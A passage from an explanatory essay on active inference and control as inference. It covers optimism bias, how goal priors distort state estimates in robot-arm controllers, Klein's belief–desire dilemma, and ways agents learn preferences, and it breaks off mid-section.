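The world model still contains the figure of 0.1, but the distribution that guides the action treats the good outcome as almost certain. *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (2018) describes this as an assumption that the next state will "conspire" to make good outcomes more likely. Levine's tutorial *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018) is the usual reference for the problem. Millidge, Seth and colleagues summarise his point as the agent behaving as if it could change the dynamics of the world at will to avoid bad outcomes.

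One can also explain the same choice without any false belief. *On Stochastic Optimal Control and Reinforcement Learning by Approximate Inference* (Rawlik, Toussaint and Vijayakumar, 2012) treats the result of applying Bayesian inference directly as risk-sensitive control, which reflects a preference about risk. An agent that knew the true odds and cared only about the probability that O = 1 would also gamble, because the risky act gives it a 10% chance of doing well and the safe act only 5%. To such an agent, −3 is nearly as bad as −10. The gambler's choice is therefore consistent with either ordinary preferences and an overoptimistic forecast or unusual preferences and an accurate forecast.

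The size of the effect depends on the scale of the rewards. The formula in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* divides the rewards by a temperature τ before taking the exponential, then multiplies the logarithm by τ. With τ = 1 the risky act scores −2.30. With τ = 10 it scores −8.41, which is close to its true expected reward. The safe act scores higher once τ exceeds about 1.3. If every act has a certain outcome, the problem disappears at any temperature, because there is no good luck to assume.

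The problem also arises in engineering. *Efficient Stochastic Optimal Control through Approximate Bayesian Input Inference* (2021) presents a controller that infers its inputs, and warns that the controller's optimism can lead it to prefer trajectories that violate the dynamics. The controller also effectively becomes more risk-seeking as the average cost falls, so it becomes more optimistic as it gets better at the task.

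The usual repair starts by rewriting the inference as a search for a distribution over what will happen. The agent looks for the distribution with the highest expected reward, minus a penalty for departing from the model. If it can choose both its actions and the world's responses, it can assume that the risky act almost always succeeds. This adds a divergence penalty of 2.30 nats but raises the expected reward by much more, from −9 to almost 0. The repair prevents this by requiring the distribution to use the model's own transition probabilities, so that only the policy can vary. The risky act then scores −9 and the safe one −3, and the agent takes the risk with probability 0.0025, or about once in 400 choices.

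With this restriction, the method becomes maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, in which an agent seeks reward and gets a bonus for keeping its actions varied. According to *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026), practical methods such as Soft Actor-Critic, a widely used learning algorithm, work this way. The restricted calculation is no longer plain conditioning on success, though, because the designer must specify which of the agent's beliefs the goal may influence.

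Storing the goal separately is therefore not enough. Adamiat and colleagues' controller has a separate factor for its preferences, but ordinary message passing conditions every uncertain variable on every factor, so the preferences also affect the agent's predictions of how the car will move. In a noisy world, the same optimism could enter through these predictions unless the designer blocked it.

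Expected free energy avoids the problem in this example, even though its model is tilted. The agent first predicts each plan's outcomes with its accurate model, then compares them with C. If C is proportional to the exponential of reward, the expected free energy is 8.72 nats for the risky act and 3.05 for the safe one, so the agent gambles with probability 0.0034. This is close to the probability under the repaired version of control as inference and far from the 0.67 under the exact version. An active-inference agent of this kind can therefore have more accurate beliefs about its prospects than an agent that conditions an untilted model on success.

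### The case for each choice

The strongest reason to keep the world model free of goals is that the agent can then reuse it for a new goal, as the delivery robot reuses its map. Errors are also easier to find, because a failed prediction shows that something is wrong with the model. If the model is tilted toward a goal, a failed prediction may only mean that the agent has not yet reached that goal.

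Millidge's thesis adds safety as a reason to keep goals out of the world model. In partly observed worlds, control as inference has extra terms that keep the agent in regions where it understands how states change and produce observations. This makes the agent cautious, which is useful when exploring is expensive or when the agent learns from recorded data and would do badly in situations the data don't cover.

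The same caution is a weakness when an agent has to explore. Kandemir and Çelikok write that control as inference is known to explore badly because it ignores the agent's uncertainty about its own model, which the information gain in active inference captures. But they prove that information gain in its usual form also guides exploration poorly. They measure regret, the total reward an agent loses compared with one that knows the world and acts optimally. When either kind of agent chooses actions by the softmax formula, regret can grow in proportion to the number of episodes, so the agent may keep losing reward however long it learns.

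An agent that always takes the highest-scoring action can stop exploring too early and never return to the best action. Information gain about an action's effects shrinks roughly as 1/N, where N is the number of times the agent has tried the action, but uncertainty about the action's value shrinks only as 1/√N. After 100 tries, the information gain is down to about a hundredth of its original size, while the uncertainty is still about a tenth. Kandemir and Çelikok correct this by taking the square root of the information gain. For a fixed reward, the corrected agent has no better guarantee than one that counts its visits. But because information gain doesn't depend on any goal, the corrected agent has an advantage over one whose exploration depends on the current reward when someone chooses new goals based on what the agent has already learned. This is a good reason for an agent to explore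 the world in general, but it doesn't require a tilted model.

Millidge's thesis also separates the choice of objective from the choice of where value enters the model. An "evidence" objective maximises the expected log probability of the desired outcomes, while a "divergence" objective matches the predicted distribution to the desired one. In a simulation, Millidge fitted a predicted distribution to a desired distribution with peaks at 1 and 4. The evidence objective produced a single sharp spike, while the divergence objective reproduced both peaks almost exactly. Information-seeking comes from the divergence objective, which favours a broad range of future observations. A modeller can combine that objective with either way of encoding value, so information-seeking alone is not a reason to bias the generative model.

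Tilting the model lets a designer write down a complicated goal directly, such as a desired distribution that changes over time. But Millidge doubts that this matters much in practice, because the probability of doing well can be any function of the states, actions or observations.

The remaining argument is that a tilted model takes less effort to learn. Millidge's thesis links active inference to enactive views of the mind, which treat perception as part of acting and not as a step that first builds a neutral picture of the world. If perception exists to support action, an accurate model of everything is unnecessary. A seed-eating bird needs to know a great deal about seeds and almost nothing about the colour of the gravel between them, and a model shaped by its preferences would spend no effort on gravel. For an animal with little time and a small brain, this could be a large saving.

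But a model saves resources by leaving things out, which it can do without being biased. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley say that even their accurate model need not cover the agent's whole world, only the parts that matter for action. A seed-eating bird could have a small model that is right about seeds. A biased model would also predict more seeds than there are, which saves nothing by itself. In the design with a temporary copy, the agent has to learn the accurate model anyway before it can bias it. A biased model could save resources only if the agent never learned an accurate one, and the agent would then have to learn again to pursue a different goal.

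## Does a goal stored as a prior distort the estimate of the present?

An agent whose only model is biased towards its goals should have trouble working out where it is, which is why Millidge and colleagues also gave their agent an accurate model. Engineers have measured this problem in robot arms. *Unbiased Active Inference for Classical Control* (Baioumy, Pezzato and colleagues, 2022) analyses the standard active-inference controller for such arms. The controller uses a goal prior, a prior over the arm's present state that is centred on the target, so it estimates the arm's position accurately only once the arm has reached the target.

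### An arm that cannot reach its target

In the simplest case, the arm has one joint and one position sensor. The sensor's reading is o and the target is g. The controller keeps an estimate μ of the position and an estimate μ′ of the velocity. Its prior describes an arm that glides to the target at a speed equal to the remaining distance, g − μ. The free energy is then

F = (o − μ)² / 2vₒ + (μ′ − (g − μ))² / 2vₚ + constant

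Here vₒ is the variance of the sensor's noise and vₚ is the variance of the goal prior. The first term penalises an estimate that departs from the reading. The second penalises an estimated velocity that differs from the one the prior expects. To find where the estimate settles, Baioumy and colleagues set the derivative with respect to μ to zero:

−(o − μ) / vₒ + (μ′ + μ − g) / vₚ = 0

μ = (vₚ o + vₒ g − vₒ μ′) / (vₚ + vₒ)

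If the estimated velocity is zero, the estimate is a weighted average of the reading and the target, with each weighted by the other's variance. This is the same precision-weighted average as the thermostat's, written with variances.

Suppose an obstacle holds the arm at 0 while the target is 1. If the goal prior and the sensor have equal variances, the controller estimates the arm's position as 0.5. With a sensor variance of 1, the estimate is 0.91 if the goal prior's variance is 0.1, and 0.09 if it is 10. The controller never revises its goal prior, so the estimate stays wrong for as long as the obstacle is there.

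The same error moves the arm. The motor command changes at a rate proportional to the gap between the estimate and the reading, divided by the sensor's variance. Substituting the formula for the estimate gives (g − o) / (vₒ + vₚ), so this rate depends on the sum of the two variances, while the error in the estimate depends on their ratio.

| Goal-prior variance | Sensor variance | Estimate (true position 0, target 1) | Rate at which the push grows |
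|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

A controller of this kind can't move the arm without some error in its estimate, but the last row shows that the error can be tiny. A very precise sensor keeps the estimate close to the truth, and the controller multiplies the remaining error by a hundred when it divides by the sensor's small variance. But this also multiplies the sensor's noise by a hundred. A designer also can't simply choose this row, because the variance is supposed to match the sensor's actual noise.

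### Wrong noise levels, false alarms and growing effort

Some controllers learn the sensor's variance as they work. The rule derived from the free energy sets it to the average squared gap between reading and estimate, so a biased estimate produces a biased variance. Suppose the blocked arm has a perfect sensor, a goal-prior variance of 0.1 and an initial assumed sensor variance of 1. The first estimate is 0.91, so the learned variance is about 0.83. The new variance changes the estimate, which changes the variance again, until the variance settles at 0.79 even though the sensor has no noise. If the goal prior's variance is 1 instead, the learned variance falls towards zero. Baioumy and colleagues conclude that the learned variance measures a mixture of sensor noise and how aggressively the controller acts, rather than noise alone. The learned variance is accurate if the arm starts at its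 target.

A similar problem affects fault detection. A robot can check its sensors by comparing their readings with the controller's predictions, since a large gap suggests a broken sensor. But in the blocked arm, the gap is large even though the sensor works. Baioumy, Pezzato and colleagues (2021), in *Fault-tolerant Control of Robot Manipulators with Sensory Faults using Unbiased Active Inference*, showed that the gap also jumps whenever the target changes abruptly, as it does when a robot picks something up and puts it elsewhere. An earlier version of the scheme avoided false alarms with a very high alarm threshold, which makes small faults hard to detect.

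The third consequence is what engineers call integrator windup. While the obstacle holds the arm, the gap between estimate and reading stays the same, and the motor command keeps rising until the motor reaches its limit. When the obstacle gives way, the built-up command drives the arm past its target.

### The limit in which the estimate is the target

Baltieri and Buckley, who derived PID control from active inference, took the bias to its extreme. They gave their simulated car very strong priors about its speed, along with a model in which the speed returns to its target almost instantly. The car's estimate of its own speed then equals the target, whatever the speedometer shows. The rate of change of the control signal reduces to

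πₒ (g − o) + πₒ′ (g′ − o′) + πₒ″ (g″ − o″)

where o is the measured speed, o′ and o″ are its first and second rates of change, and g, g′ and g″ are their targets. This is the PID law in what engineers call its velocity form. The three precisions are the integral, proportional and derivative gains, so the numbers that an engineer tunes by hand correspond to the agent's confidence in its sensors.

In their simulation, which leaves out the derivative term, the car has a target of 10 km/h. When an external force such as wind changes its speed, the controller brings it back after a short transition. The estimate the controller uses contains no information about how fast the car is going, so it is better described as a setpoint than as a belief about the speed. But the equations don't mark a point where it stops being a belief. In Baioumy and colleagues' 2021 paper, a single parameter, the rate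 at which the model expects the arm to approach its target, moves the controller between pure estimation and PID control. At zero the controller only estimates and never acts, and as the rate goes to infinity it becomes a PID controller.

Baltieri and Buckley recommend the velocity form partly because it is a natural way to avoid windup, which seems to conflict with the windup that Baioumy and colleagues report. The difference probably depends on what sums the increments. Engineers use the velocity form when a device outside the controller sums them, and if that device has its own limit, the sum can stop there. A plain implementation that sums the increments itself needs an explicit rule for when to stop.

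### Moving the target into the prior over actions

The remedy that Baioumy and colleagues propose is to make the action a variable in the model and to give it the target. The model becomes a product of three factors:

p(x, u, o) = p(u | x) p(o | x) p(x)

Here x is the state of the arm and u is the action. The prior over actions, p(u | x), is centred on whatever an ordinary controller would do in state x to reach the target. The prior over the state, p(x), is centred on a prediction x̂, which the controller makes by moving its last estimate forward at the estimated velocity. With vₓ as the variance of that prediction, the estimate settles at

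μ = (vₓ o + vₒ x̂) / (vₓ + vₒ)

The formula has the same form as before, with the prediction replacing the target. A Kalman filter, the standard method for tracking a moving object from noisy readings, combines prediction and measurement in this way. If the arm is stuck at 0, the prediction soon matches the reading, and the estimate is 0.

The target can still bias the estimate. Because the prior over actions depends on the state, a mismatch between the action taken and the action the prior recommends also affects the estimate. In the basic version, the action converges to the recommended one and the mismatch disappears. But Baioumy and colleagues also suggest an optional second prior centred on zero action, which penalises effort. With both priors, the action settles at a compromise and the mismatch remains. If every variance and the controller's gain are 1, and the state estimate minimises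 the whole free energy, the estimate for the arm stuck at 0 settles at 0.33, because an arm nearer its target needs less effort. Control as inference is affected by the same kind of optimism, which a designer can prevent by leaving the action terms out of the state update.

Fault detection is easier with the basic version because the gap between reading and estimate no longer depends on the target. The engineer can choose the highest acceptable probability of a false alarm and calculate the threshold from it. Baioumy and colleagues tested this in 2021 on a simulated arm with two joints, an encoder (a position sensor) on each, and a camera. Eight seconds into the movement, the first joint's encoder froze. The controller detected the fault, reduced the encoder's precision to zero and relied on the camera within 60 milliseconds. The first joint ended 0.003 radians from its target, compared with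 0.167 when the controller kept using the frozen encoder. Removing the goal's pull on the estimate therefore does not protect it from a bad sensor. In *Towards Stochastic Fault-tolerant Control using Precision Learning and Active Inference*, Baioumy, Pezzato and colleagues (2021) went on to learn each sensor's precision continuously as a measure of its health, so that the controller gradually ignores a failing sensor.

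### Experiments on two arms

The 2022 paper compares the two controllers on a simulated arm with two joints. In one run, an obstacle stopped the arm for three seconds. At the fourth second, the first joint's sensor read −0.355 radians, the target was −0.2, and both variances were 1. The biased controller's estimate was −0.304, about a third of the way from the reading to the target. If the estimated velocity had been zero, the estimate would have been halfway, at −0.278. But the controller estimated that the joint was moving towards the target at 0.053 radians per second, and the formula subtracts that velocity.

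Baioumy and colleagues then ran 100 reaching tasks with each controller. In the blocked condition, an obstacle stopped the arm for one to three seconds, starting at a random moment. The table gives the averages.

| Measure | Biased, path free | Unbiased, path free | Biased, path blocked | Unbiased, path blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error of the position estimate (radians) | 0.042 | 0.0004 | 0.170 | 0.0005 |
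| Overshoot | 0.1% | 8.4% | 43.9% | 11.7% |
| Settling time (seconds) | 3.7 | 5.2 | 5.0 | 5.9 |
| Final distance from target (radians) | 0.00003 | 0.0058 | 0.00006 | 0.0053 |

The biased controller's estimates were about a hundred times worse on a free path and more than three hundred times worse on a blocked one. Yet on the free path it settled faster, overshot less and ended closer to its target. A wrong estimate does little harm when the arm can move to make it true, which is the case defenders of the theory usually describe, but it does harm when something blocks the movement.

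The real robot was a Franka Emika Panda arm with seven joints. When the target moved back and forth in a smooth wave, the biased controller never caught up with it, even after a four-second run-in. When a person pushed, pulled and held the arm, it overshot badly after release, which Baioumy and colleagues consider dangerous around people and delicate goods such as fruit. The unbiased controller did much better in both tests, but they report these results only as plots, without summary numbers. The tracking result is also weak evidence about the goal prior, because they attribute it partly to the biased controller being unable to take a target velocity and partly to the cautious tuning that limits its overshoot. Much of the difference in overshoot likewise arises because the unbiased controller can cap its integral term. The errors in the position estimate are the clearest evidence, since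 they follow directly from where the target enters the model.

Baioumy and colleagues state that these limitations come from how the standard controller is built and are not inherent in active inference. Their remedy supports this, because it still minimises a free energy to find both the estimate and the action. But the controller they criticise is not unusual. *Active Inference in Robotics and Artificial Agents* (Lanillos, Meo and colleagues, 2021), a survey that shares two authors with the 2022 paper, calls it an important consequence of active inference that a robot's preferences drive both its state estimation and its control. It adds that the original work left actions out of the generative model. Active inference can therefore avoid the fault, but its early formulations have it.

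### What the coupling offers in return

Some theorists see the mixing of estimation and control as a strength. Under the separation principle of classical control theory, an engineer can design the best estimator and the best controller independently and then join them. The result is optimal only under certain conditions, including linear dynamics, noise of a known size and knowledge of every force on the system. Active inference drops the principle, and *The modularity of action and perception revisited* (2018) argues that this is an advantage because perception and action in living things are not separate modules.

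Baltieri and Buckley (2019), in *Nonmodular architectures of cognitive systems based on active inference*, tested this with a simulated one-kilogram block that had to be brought to rest at position 0 on a frictionless surface. A design that followed the separation principle succeeded from five random starting points. When an outside force that was missing from its model began to push the block, the block drifted away from the target, and the estimates of its position and velocity were wrong. The active-inference agent coped with the unknown force, although its model was false from the start and included an imaginary spring that pulled the block to the target and an imaginary damper that slowed it down.

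This is a fair warning that a separate estimator is only as good as its model, but it is weaker support for a biased estimate. Baltieri and Buckley show that in linear systems the active-inference agent's robustness is equivalent to integral control, which accumulates the error until the push cancels the unknown force. An engineer can add integral control to a design with a separate estimator, and the unbiased arm controller already has it because it acts as a PID controller.

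### Perception during human movement

People may not work like either arm, and the evidence about them is less direct. In the force-matching task, a device presses on a participant's finger, and the participant then tries to reproduce the force by pressing on the same finger with the other hand. People usually press harder than the device did, but they come much closer when they control the force indirectly, for example with a slider. This suggests that a self-produced touch feels weaker than the same touch from outside. Brown and colleagues propose that this happens because the brain gives sensory evidence lower precision during movement.

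The task shows that acting changes perception without suspending it, since participants still feel the press and push harder to match a stronger one. But a simple pull towards the goal would change perception in the opposite direction. Suppose someone wants to produce 2 newtons and is currently producing 1. By the biased arm's formula with equal variances, she would feel 1.5, which is more than the real force, so she would have no reason to go past 2. Low precision explains the overshoot only if it makes a touch feel weaker as well as less certain, which is a further assumption. The older explanation, that the brain predicts the touch its own command will cause and subtracts part of it, accounts for the direction of the error without that assumption.

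Reaching movements are the other main source of evidence. The mid-course corrections that Yon and colleagues cite show that perception isn't completely suspended, because new sensory information plainly affects the movement. However, they don't show that the person has an accurate estimate of where her hand is. Baltieri and Buckley's car corrects for wind even though its estimate of its speed always stays at the target. A controller with a biased estimate can correct for a disturbance by acting on the gap between its sensor reading and its goal.

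Speech is a harder test, because the speaker hears the error but the muscles are driven by a different sense. *Active inference and speech motor control* reviews experiments in which participants hear their own voice through headphones within 50 milliseconds, with its pitch or vowel sound shifted. If the voice sounds too high, they lower it without noticing, typically after 100 to 150 milliseconds. Their muscles feel exactly as predicted, so a reflex that compares predicted and actual muscle sensations would have no error to correct. The brain has to use what it hears, and what it knows about how mouth positions produce sounds, while the person is still talking. By contrast, a push on the jaw produces a muscle response in as little as 20 milliseconds, which a reflex could explain.

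Speakers also learn from these errors. In a study described in the review, Hantzsch and colleagues pooled data from more than 90 participants who heard random shifts, and found that the correction after a single altered trial carried over into the next, unaltered one. This suggests that speakers revise some of their predictions even when the error is unreliable. The review's own active-inference account keeps the intended sound fixed while the speaker updates a belief about the sound that the current mouth position produces. That fits the data, but it uses two auditory predictions, only one of which changes with evidence.

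None of these findings measures a shift towards the goal as the robot experiments do. A more direct study would stop a person's hand partway through a reach and ask her where it is. On the goal-prior account, her answers should err towards the target, and by more when her senses are less reliable. Similar errors could come from a forecast of the movement based on her motor command. The experimenter would therefore have to hold the hand long enough for that forecast to be corrected. Researchers could also test artificial agents by blocking their actions in this way.

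### Which versions of the theory this affects

The robot results count against versions in which the prediction that drives action is also the prior for the present state. The optimistic branch is one of these when it lets a strong prediction about the hand both move it and determine where the person takes it to be. Priorelli and Stoianov accept the resulting bias as part of how movement works. The arm experiments show that movement can be good despite this bias, but also that the bias does harm when the movement fails. A defender can reduce the harm by confining the biased prediction to the spinal reflex and letting vision and hearing inform a separate estimate. The evidence from speech fits that arrangement better than it fits a single estimate for everything.

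Versions of active inference that apply preferences only to future outcomes avoid this distortion, because the preferences never enter the estimate of the present. For example, the controller in *Benchmarking Generative Trajectory Models for Active-Inference Control* (2026) infers the present state from its model and observations alone, then uses the goal only to score possible action sequences. If an obstacle stopped an arm with this controller, the estimate of the arm's position would follow the sensor, and the target would affect only what the arm tried next.

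## What happens to a goal when the evidence contradicts it?

The arm controllers in the last section never revised their targets, however long an obstacle stayed in the way. Suppose an arm could learn and met the same obstacle a thousand times. If its stored target were a belief about where the arm tends to be, those failures would be good evidence against it, and the arm should come to expect to stop at the obstacle. If the target were a goal, the failures would show only that the arm had not reached it.

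This follows from direction of fit, which Yon and colleagues also rely on. A belief should change when the evidence contradicts it, but a goal should not change merely because it is unmet. Someone who has failed an exam five times may sensibly stop taking it, but her failures don't show that she was wrong to want to pass.

Goals do change as people learn, though. A person can lose her taste for a food that made her ill, or stop caring about winning races. A theory of goals has to allow for such changes and explain why ordinary failure doesn't cause them.

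### Klein's dilemma

Colin Klein argues in *A Humean challenge to predictive coding* (2021) that a theory with only predictions cannot explain both how an agent acts and how it learns new values. As Junker and colleagues set out the argument, a prediction such as "when I am thirsty, I drink water" drives action only if the agent cannot easily revise it. Otherwise the agent could remove the error by no longer predicting that it drinks. But to learn new values, the agent must be able to revise the prediction, as it should when it learns that the water is contaminated.

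An agent that learns by counting gets both cases wrong. Suppose its prediction is initially based on 100 bouts of thirst, 99 of which ended in a drink. In a drought it goes thirsty 50 times without drinking, and the predicted probability of a drink falls to 99/150, or 0.66. Its surprise at not drinking falls from 4.6 nats to 1.1, just when it most needs a reason to look for water. If the agent instead reads a notice saying that the well is contaminated, the count doesn't change, because reading the notice is not a bout of thirst that ended without a drink. The prediction stays at 0.99 and the agent goes on drinking. Basing the initial prediction on a million bouts would keep it from falling much in the drought, but the agent would still drink from the contaminated well.

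Junker and colleagues explain why adding a condition, as in "unless the water is contaminated, when I am thirsty, I drink water", does little to solve the problem. The condition has to govern learning as well as action, because the agent must revise the prediction after news of contamination but not after long periods of thirst. The agent also needs conditions for water that belongs to someone else, a fast before surgery, a snake beside the well and so on. These conditions interact, since a person dying of thirst may reasonably drink contaminated water, and twenty yes-or-no conditions that interact freely have more than a million combinations. An animal could not be born with all these conditions, and if it learned them from ordinary experience, the drought would again count as evidence. Klein (2018), in *What do predictive coders want?*, had already called the predictive answers to the dark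 room either empirically inadequate or computationally intractable.

Klein's solution is to separate beliefs from desires. He adopts the philosopher David Lewis's principle that "any values can go with any credences" (a credence is a degree of belief). An agent that hears about the contamination can then leave its other beliefs alone and change its desires, so that it prefers bottled drinks to tap water.

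The best reply, I think, is that the example doesn't require the agent to revise anything stubborn.

The agent's stubborn predictions are that its body will be hydrated and healthy. Its prediction that it will drink from this particular well concerns only the means, and can be as revisable as any other belief. After reading the notice, the agent forecasts that drinking will make it ill, which conflicts with the prediction of health. The snake and the fast before surgery work the same way, so the agent needs no list of exceptions. This account fits the claim of Van de Cruys and colleagues that some bodily predictions are precise from birth while others give way. It also describes the case better than Klein's solution, since news about a well doesn't change what a thirsty person ultimately wants.

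The reply has two problems. First, the agent now has to compare the forecast for each act with a standard that the forecasts don't change, which is the role of the preference distribution. Second, sometimes the end changes and not only the means, as when a retired runner stops caring about races. The stubborn prediction then has to change, and the dilemma returns.

A defender could instead say that the agent lowers the precision of a prediction when circumstances call for it. Junker and colleagues object that the theory must then explain, in terms of Bayesian inference alone, how precision changes. If the agent just chooses the precision, the theory explains the agent's choices by assuming another chooser inside the agent.

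### Preferences learned by counting

Keeping preferences in a separate distribution, C, solves the problem only if something can change C for the right reasons. Most models leave C fixed, and Torresan and colleagues note that how to specify it has had hardly any attention. But Tschantz, Millidge and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning through Active Inference*, say that one advantage of writing preferences as probabilities is that an agent can learn them by Bayesian methods.

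Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *Active inference*, built an agent that does this. It moves around a three-by-three grid in FrozenLake, a standard test problem. A Frisbee lies on one of two squares and a hole is on the other. An episode ends when the agent reaches either square or has taken 15 steps.

In the first experiments, the researchers set the preferences themselves, making the Frisbee e⁸ (about 3,000) times as probable as the hole. In one experiment they swapped the Frisbee and the hole five times in 500 episodes. After a swap, the agent walked into the hole, inferred that the layout had changed, and was back at the Frisbee after a single episode. Its average score was 98.9 out of 100. The task was easy because the agent's model already contained both layouts and it only had to infer which one applied. But it responded as a creature with separate beliefs and goals should, because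 the fall changed its estimate of where the Frisbee was but not its preference.

Sajid and colleagues then removed the preferences and let the agent learn its own. The agent kept a count for each outcome at each time step, starting at 1, and increased the count whenever the outcome occurred. Its preference for an outcome was that outcome's share of the total. The agent could also learn its likelihood, A, by the same rule, with counts that started at 5. *Exploration and preference satisfaction trade-off in reward-free learning* (2021) extends the method to preferences over hidden states, with a learning rate that sets how much each occurrence adds to the pseudo-counts.

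Agents came to seek whichever they kept encountering, the hole or the Frisbee. When Sajid and colleagues let an agent learn its likelihood and its preferences together, it began by exploring, because every square offered information. After five trials it went straight to the hole. They describe the agent as observing its own behaviour and concluding "I am the sort of creature that enjoys spending time in holes".

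A simplified version shows why this happens. Suppose the agent chooses between a plan that is certain to lead to the hole and one that is certain to lead to the Frisbee, and neither offers any information. The risk of each plan is then the negative logarithm of its outcome's probability under C, so the softmax formula selects the plans in proportion to their counts. At first the agent is equally likely to choose either. One fall raises the probability of choosing the hole to 2/3, and five falls in a row raise it to 6/7. This process is known as Pólya's urn, in which someone draws a ball at random and returns it with another of the same colour. The long-run share of each colour is equally likely to settle at any value between 0 and 1. The agent's final preference therefore depends on early luck rather than on any difference between the hole and the Frisbee.

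An agent following the same rule would lose a goal merely because it was unmet. Suppose the agent from the earlier example, which prefers red, stores its preference as nine counts for red and one for blue. After it observes blue 90 times, its preference for red falls to 9/100, so it now prefers blue.

Junker and colleagues object with a story about a visitor to an Italian village that has one restaurant. The visitor orders at random, keeps a tally, and notices that spaghetti is slightly ahead. It then orders spaghetti more often, which increases the tally, until it eats spaghetti every night for the rest of its life. The story leaves out how the food tastes. People often know after one bite whether they like a dish, can tire of a favourite, and don't need repeated experience to dislike pain. The visitor also expects spaghetti every evening, and it is hard to see how, under this rule, it could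 ever like one dish and expect another.

The objection is strong because the counting rule reverses the usual direction of explanation. Mazzaglia and colleagues describe an agent that pursues its preferences in any environment and so comes to visit certain states often. Under the counting rule, an agent prefers states because it has visited them often, whatever brought it there.

Sajid and colleagues consider the hole-seeking agent successful because it learns a consistent way of behaving and maintains it over time. They accept that a designer who wanted the Frisbee would find its behaviour undesirable. But on their view, preferences belong to the agent, so nothing in the environment can make one of them wrong. They also say that the outcomes an agent has learned to achieve support its viability in that environment.

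That last claim holds only where frequent outcomes are harmless. The hole in the simulation doesn't harm the agent, while a hole in a real frozen lake would drown it. By this rule, an animal that has survived months of famine should come to prefer being hungry, because it has been hungry so often. The rule is more plausible for habits and acquired tastes, where people sometimes come to like what they are used to.

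### Preferences learned from an expert

An agent can also take its preferences from someone else's experience. *Prior Preference Learning from Experts* (Shin, Kim and Hwang, 2021) points out that designers often set the final goal as the preferred observation at every time step, but an agent on the way to a distant goal may need to prefer something different in the short term.

Shin and colleagues' method depends on a link with reinforcement learning. They show that the expected free energy of an action equals that of the next step plus that of what follows, which is the same form as the Bellman equation that reinforcement learning uses to calculate long-term value. Expected free energy therefore behaves like long-term value with the sign reversed, and the reward for each step is the outcome's value under C plus the information gained. Only the outcome's value depends on what the agent wants.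 They estimate C from an expert's demonstrations, and a standard learning algorithm can then find a policy that earns the reward. This is a form of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour. They report results comparable to those of a traditional inverse reinforcement learning method.

When a learner infers its preferences from an expert's behavior, its own failures don't affect its goal. If it misses the target a hundred times, it uses those observations to update its world model but not its preferences. The method still infers preference from frequency, but the inference is safer because an expert visits most states on purpose. It can go wrong when the expert often meets outcomes she doesn't want. For example, a taxi driver spends much of the day at red lights, so a learner that copied the frequencies would come to prefer red lights.

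### Beliefs shaped by a goal

A preference can also change an agent's beliefs by affecting which evidence the agent encounters, as with the grid agents of Torresan and colleagues. Tschantz, Seth and Buckley (2020) found a similar effect in *Learning action-oriented models through active inference* and argue that it can be useful.

A simulated bacterium looks for the source of a chemical. At each step it senses whether the concentration rises or falls in the direction it faces, then either runs one unit forward or tumbles, which turns it in a random direction. It prefers to sense a rise. It has to learn four probability distributions, one for what usually follows each action in each condition.

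Tschantz and colleagues compared four ways of choosing actions during learning: seeking preferred observations, seeking information, combining the two as expected free energy does, and acting at random. They trained 300 models for each combination of strategy and training length. They then tested each agent with learning switched off, starting it 400 units from the source and giving it 1,000 steps. Every agent used expected free energy during the test, so any difference in performance came from the learned models.

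| Strategy during learning | Accuracy of the model | Performance in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred observations only | Lowest | Little better than an untrained model, however long the training |
| Information only | Highest | Improved with training |
| Random | About as high as information only | Improved with training |
| Both, by expected free energy | Lower than information only or random | Finished close to the source after the least training |

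The agents that combined the two drives spent most of their time running up the gradient. They learned more than the other agents about the results of doing so, and much less about the other three distributions. When the researchers reversed the preferences, these agents learned most about running down the gradient instead. The preferences did not affect the models of agents that sought only information or acted at random.

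Tschantz and colleagues conclude that a model can support good behaviour because of its inaccuracies, but their results better fit the weaker claim that it can do so despite them. The successful agents benefited from concentrating their experience on one useful distribution, which left their models with errors elsewhere. The agents that performed worst had the least accurate models. The accuracy measure also gives only a model's distance from the true model, so it doesn't show that the agents became optimistic.

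The agents that sought only preferred observations illustrate what Tschantz and colleagues call a "bad bootstrap". An agent with a poor early model chooses poor actions, which produce unrepresentative data, so the model stays poor. A belief can last a long time this way even though the agent would revise it if it met the right evidence. Surviving a long period of learning is therefore not enough to show that a state is a goal.

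### Separate storage and separate updating

The models in this section separate beliefs from preferences in two ways. An agent can store them in different places, and it can update them on different evidence. The table shows the effect of each. Every agent starts with a preference of 0.9 for red and then observes blue 90 times. The preference has the weight of ten observations, except in the second row. If an agent keeps a separate forecast, the forecast starts with one count for each colour.

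| How the agent holds its preference | Preference for red afterwards | Forecast of red afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary prior serves as both | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| One prior, worth a million observations, serves as both | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Separate table, same evidence | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Separate table, only an expert's observations count | 0.90 | 0.01 |

The second row is an optimistic prior, which preserves the goal but makes the forecast false. In the third row, the preference is stored separately but still falls exactly as far as the ordinary prior does. With more observations of blue, the preference for red and the forecast of red would both approach zero. Only the agent in the last row still wants red while correctly expecting blue, and an agent with a fixed C would do the same.

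Separate updating therefore distinguishes a preference from a belief, as Junker and colleagues argue. Lewis's principle also requires it, because under the counting rule values and credences end up matching. Separate storage matters less. A programmer could put A, B and C into a single array without changing the agent's behaviour, as long as each entry still responded to the same evidence. But the agent needs at least two quantities that can vary independently, so one prior cannot serve as both preference and belief.

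Junker and colleagues go further and conclude that learning values requires a rule that isn't Bayesian, but their argument doesn't seem to require one. The visitor to the village could use Bayes' rule to learn which dishes taste good, and then prefer those, by counting good meals instead of all meals. But the visitor would then need a signal that tells a good meal from a bad one, and this is close to the reward that the prediction-only view was meant to remove.

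Separate updating does not help tell a setpoint from a biased belief in systems that have stopped learning, such as the two heating controllers from the start of the report. A good reason to change one controller's stored number would be that the occupants had changed their minds, while a good reason to change the other's would be that better records had become available.

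## Can behaviour alone tell a preference from a biased belief?

Someone who sees only when the two heaters switch on and off cannot tell why an engineer would change either controller's stored number. Whether watching for longer or running experiments would help depends on how beliefs and preferences together produce a choice. In the standard theories, many different combinations of belief and preference produce the same choice.

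### One tilted distribution, many pairs

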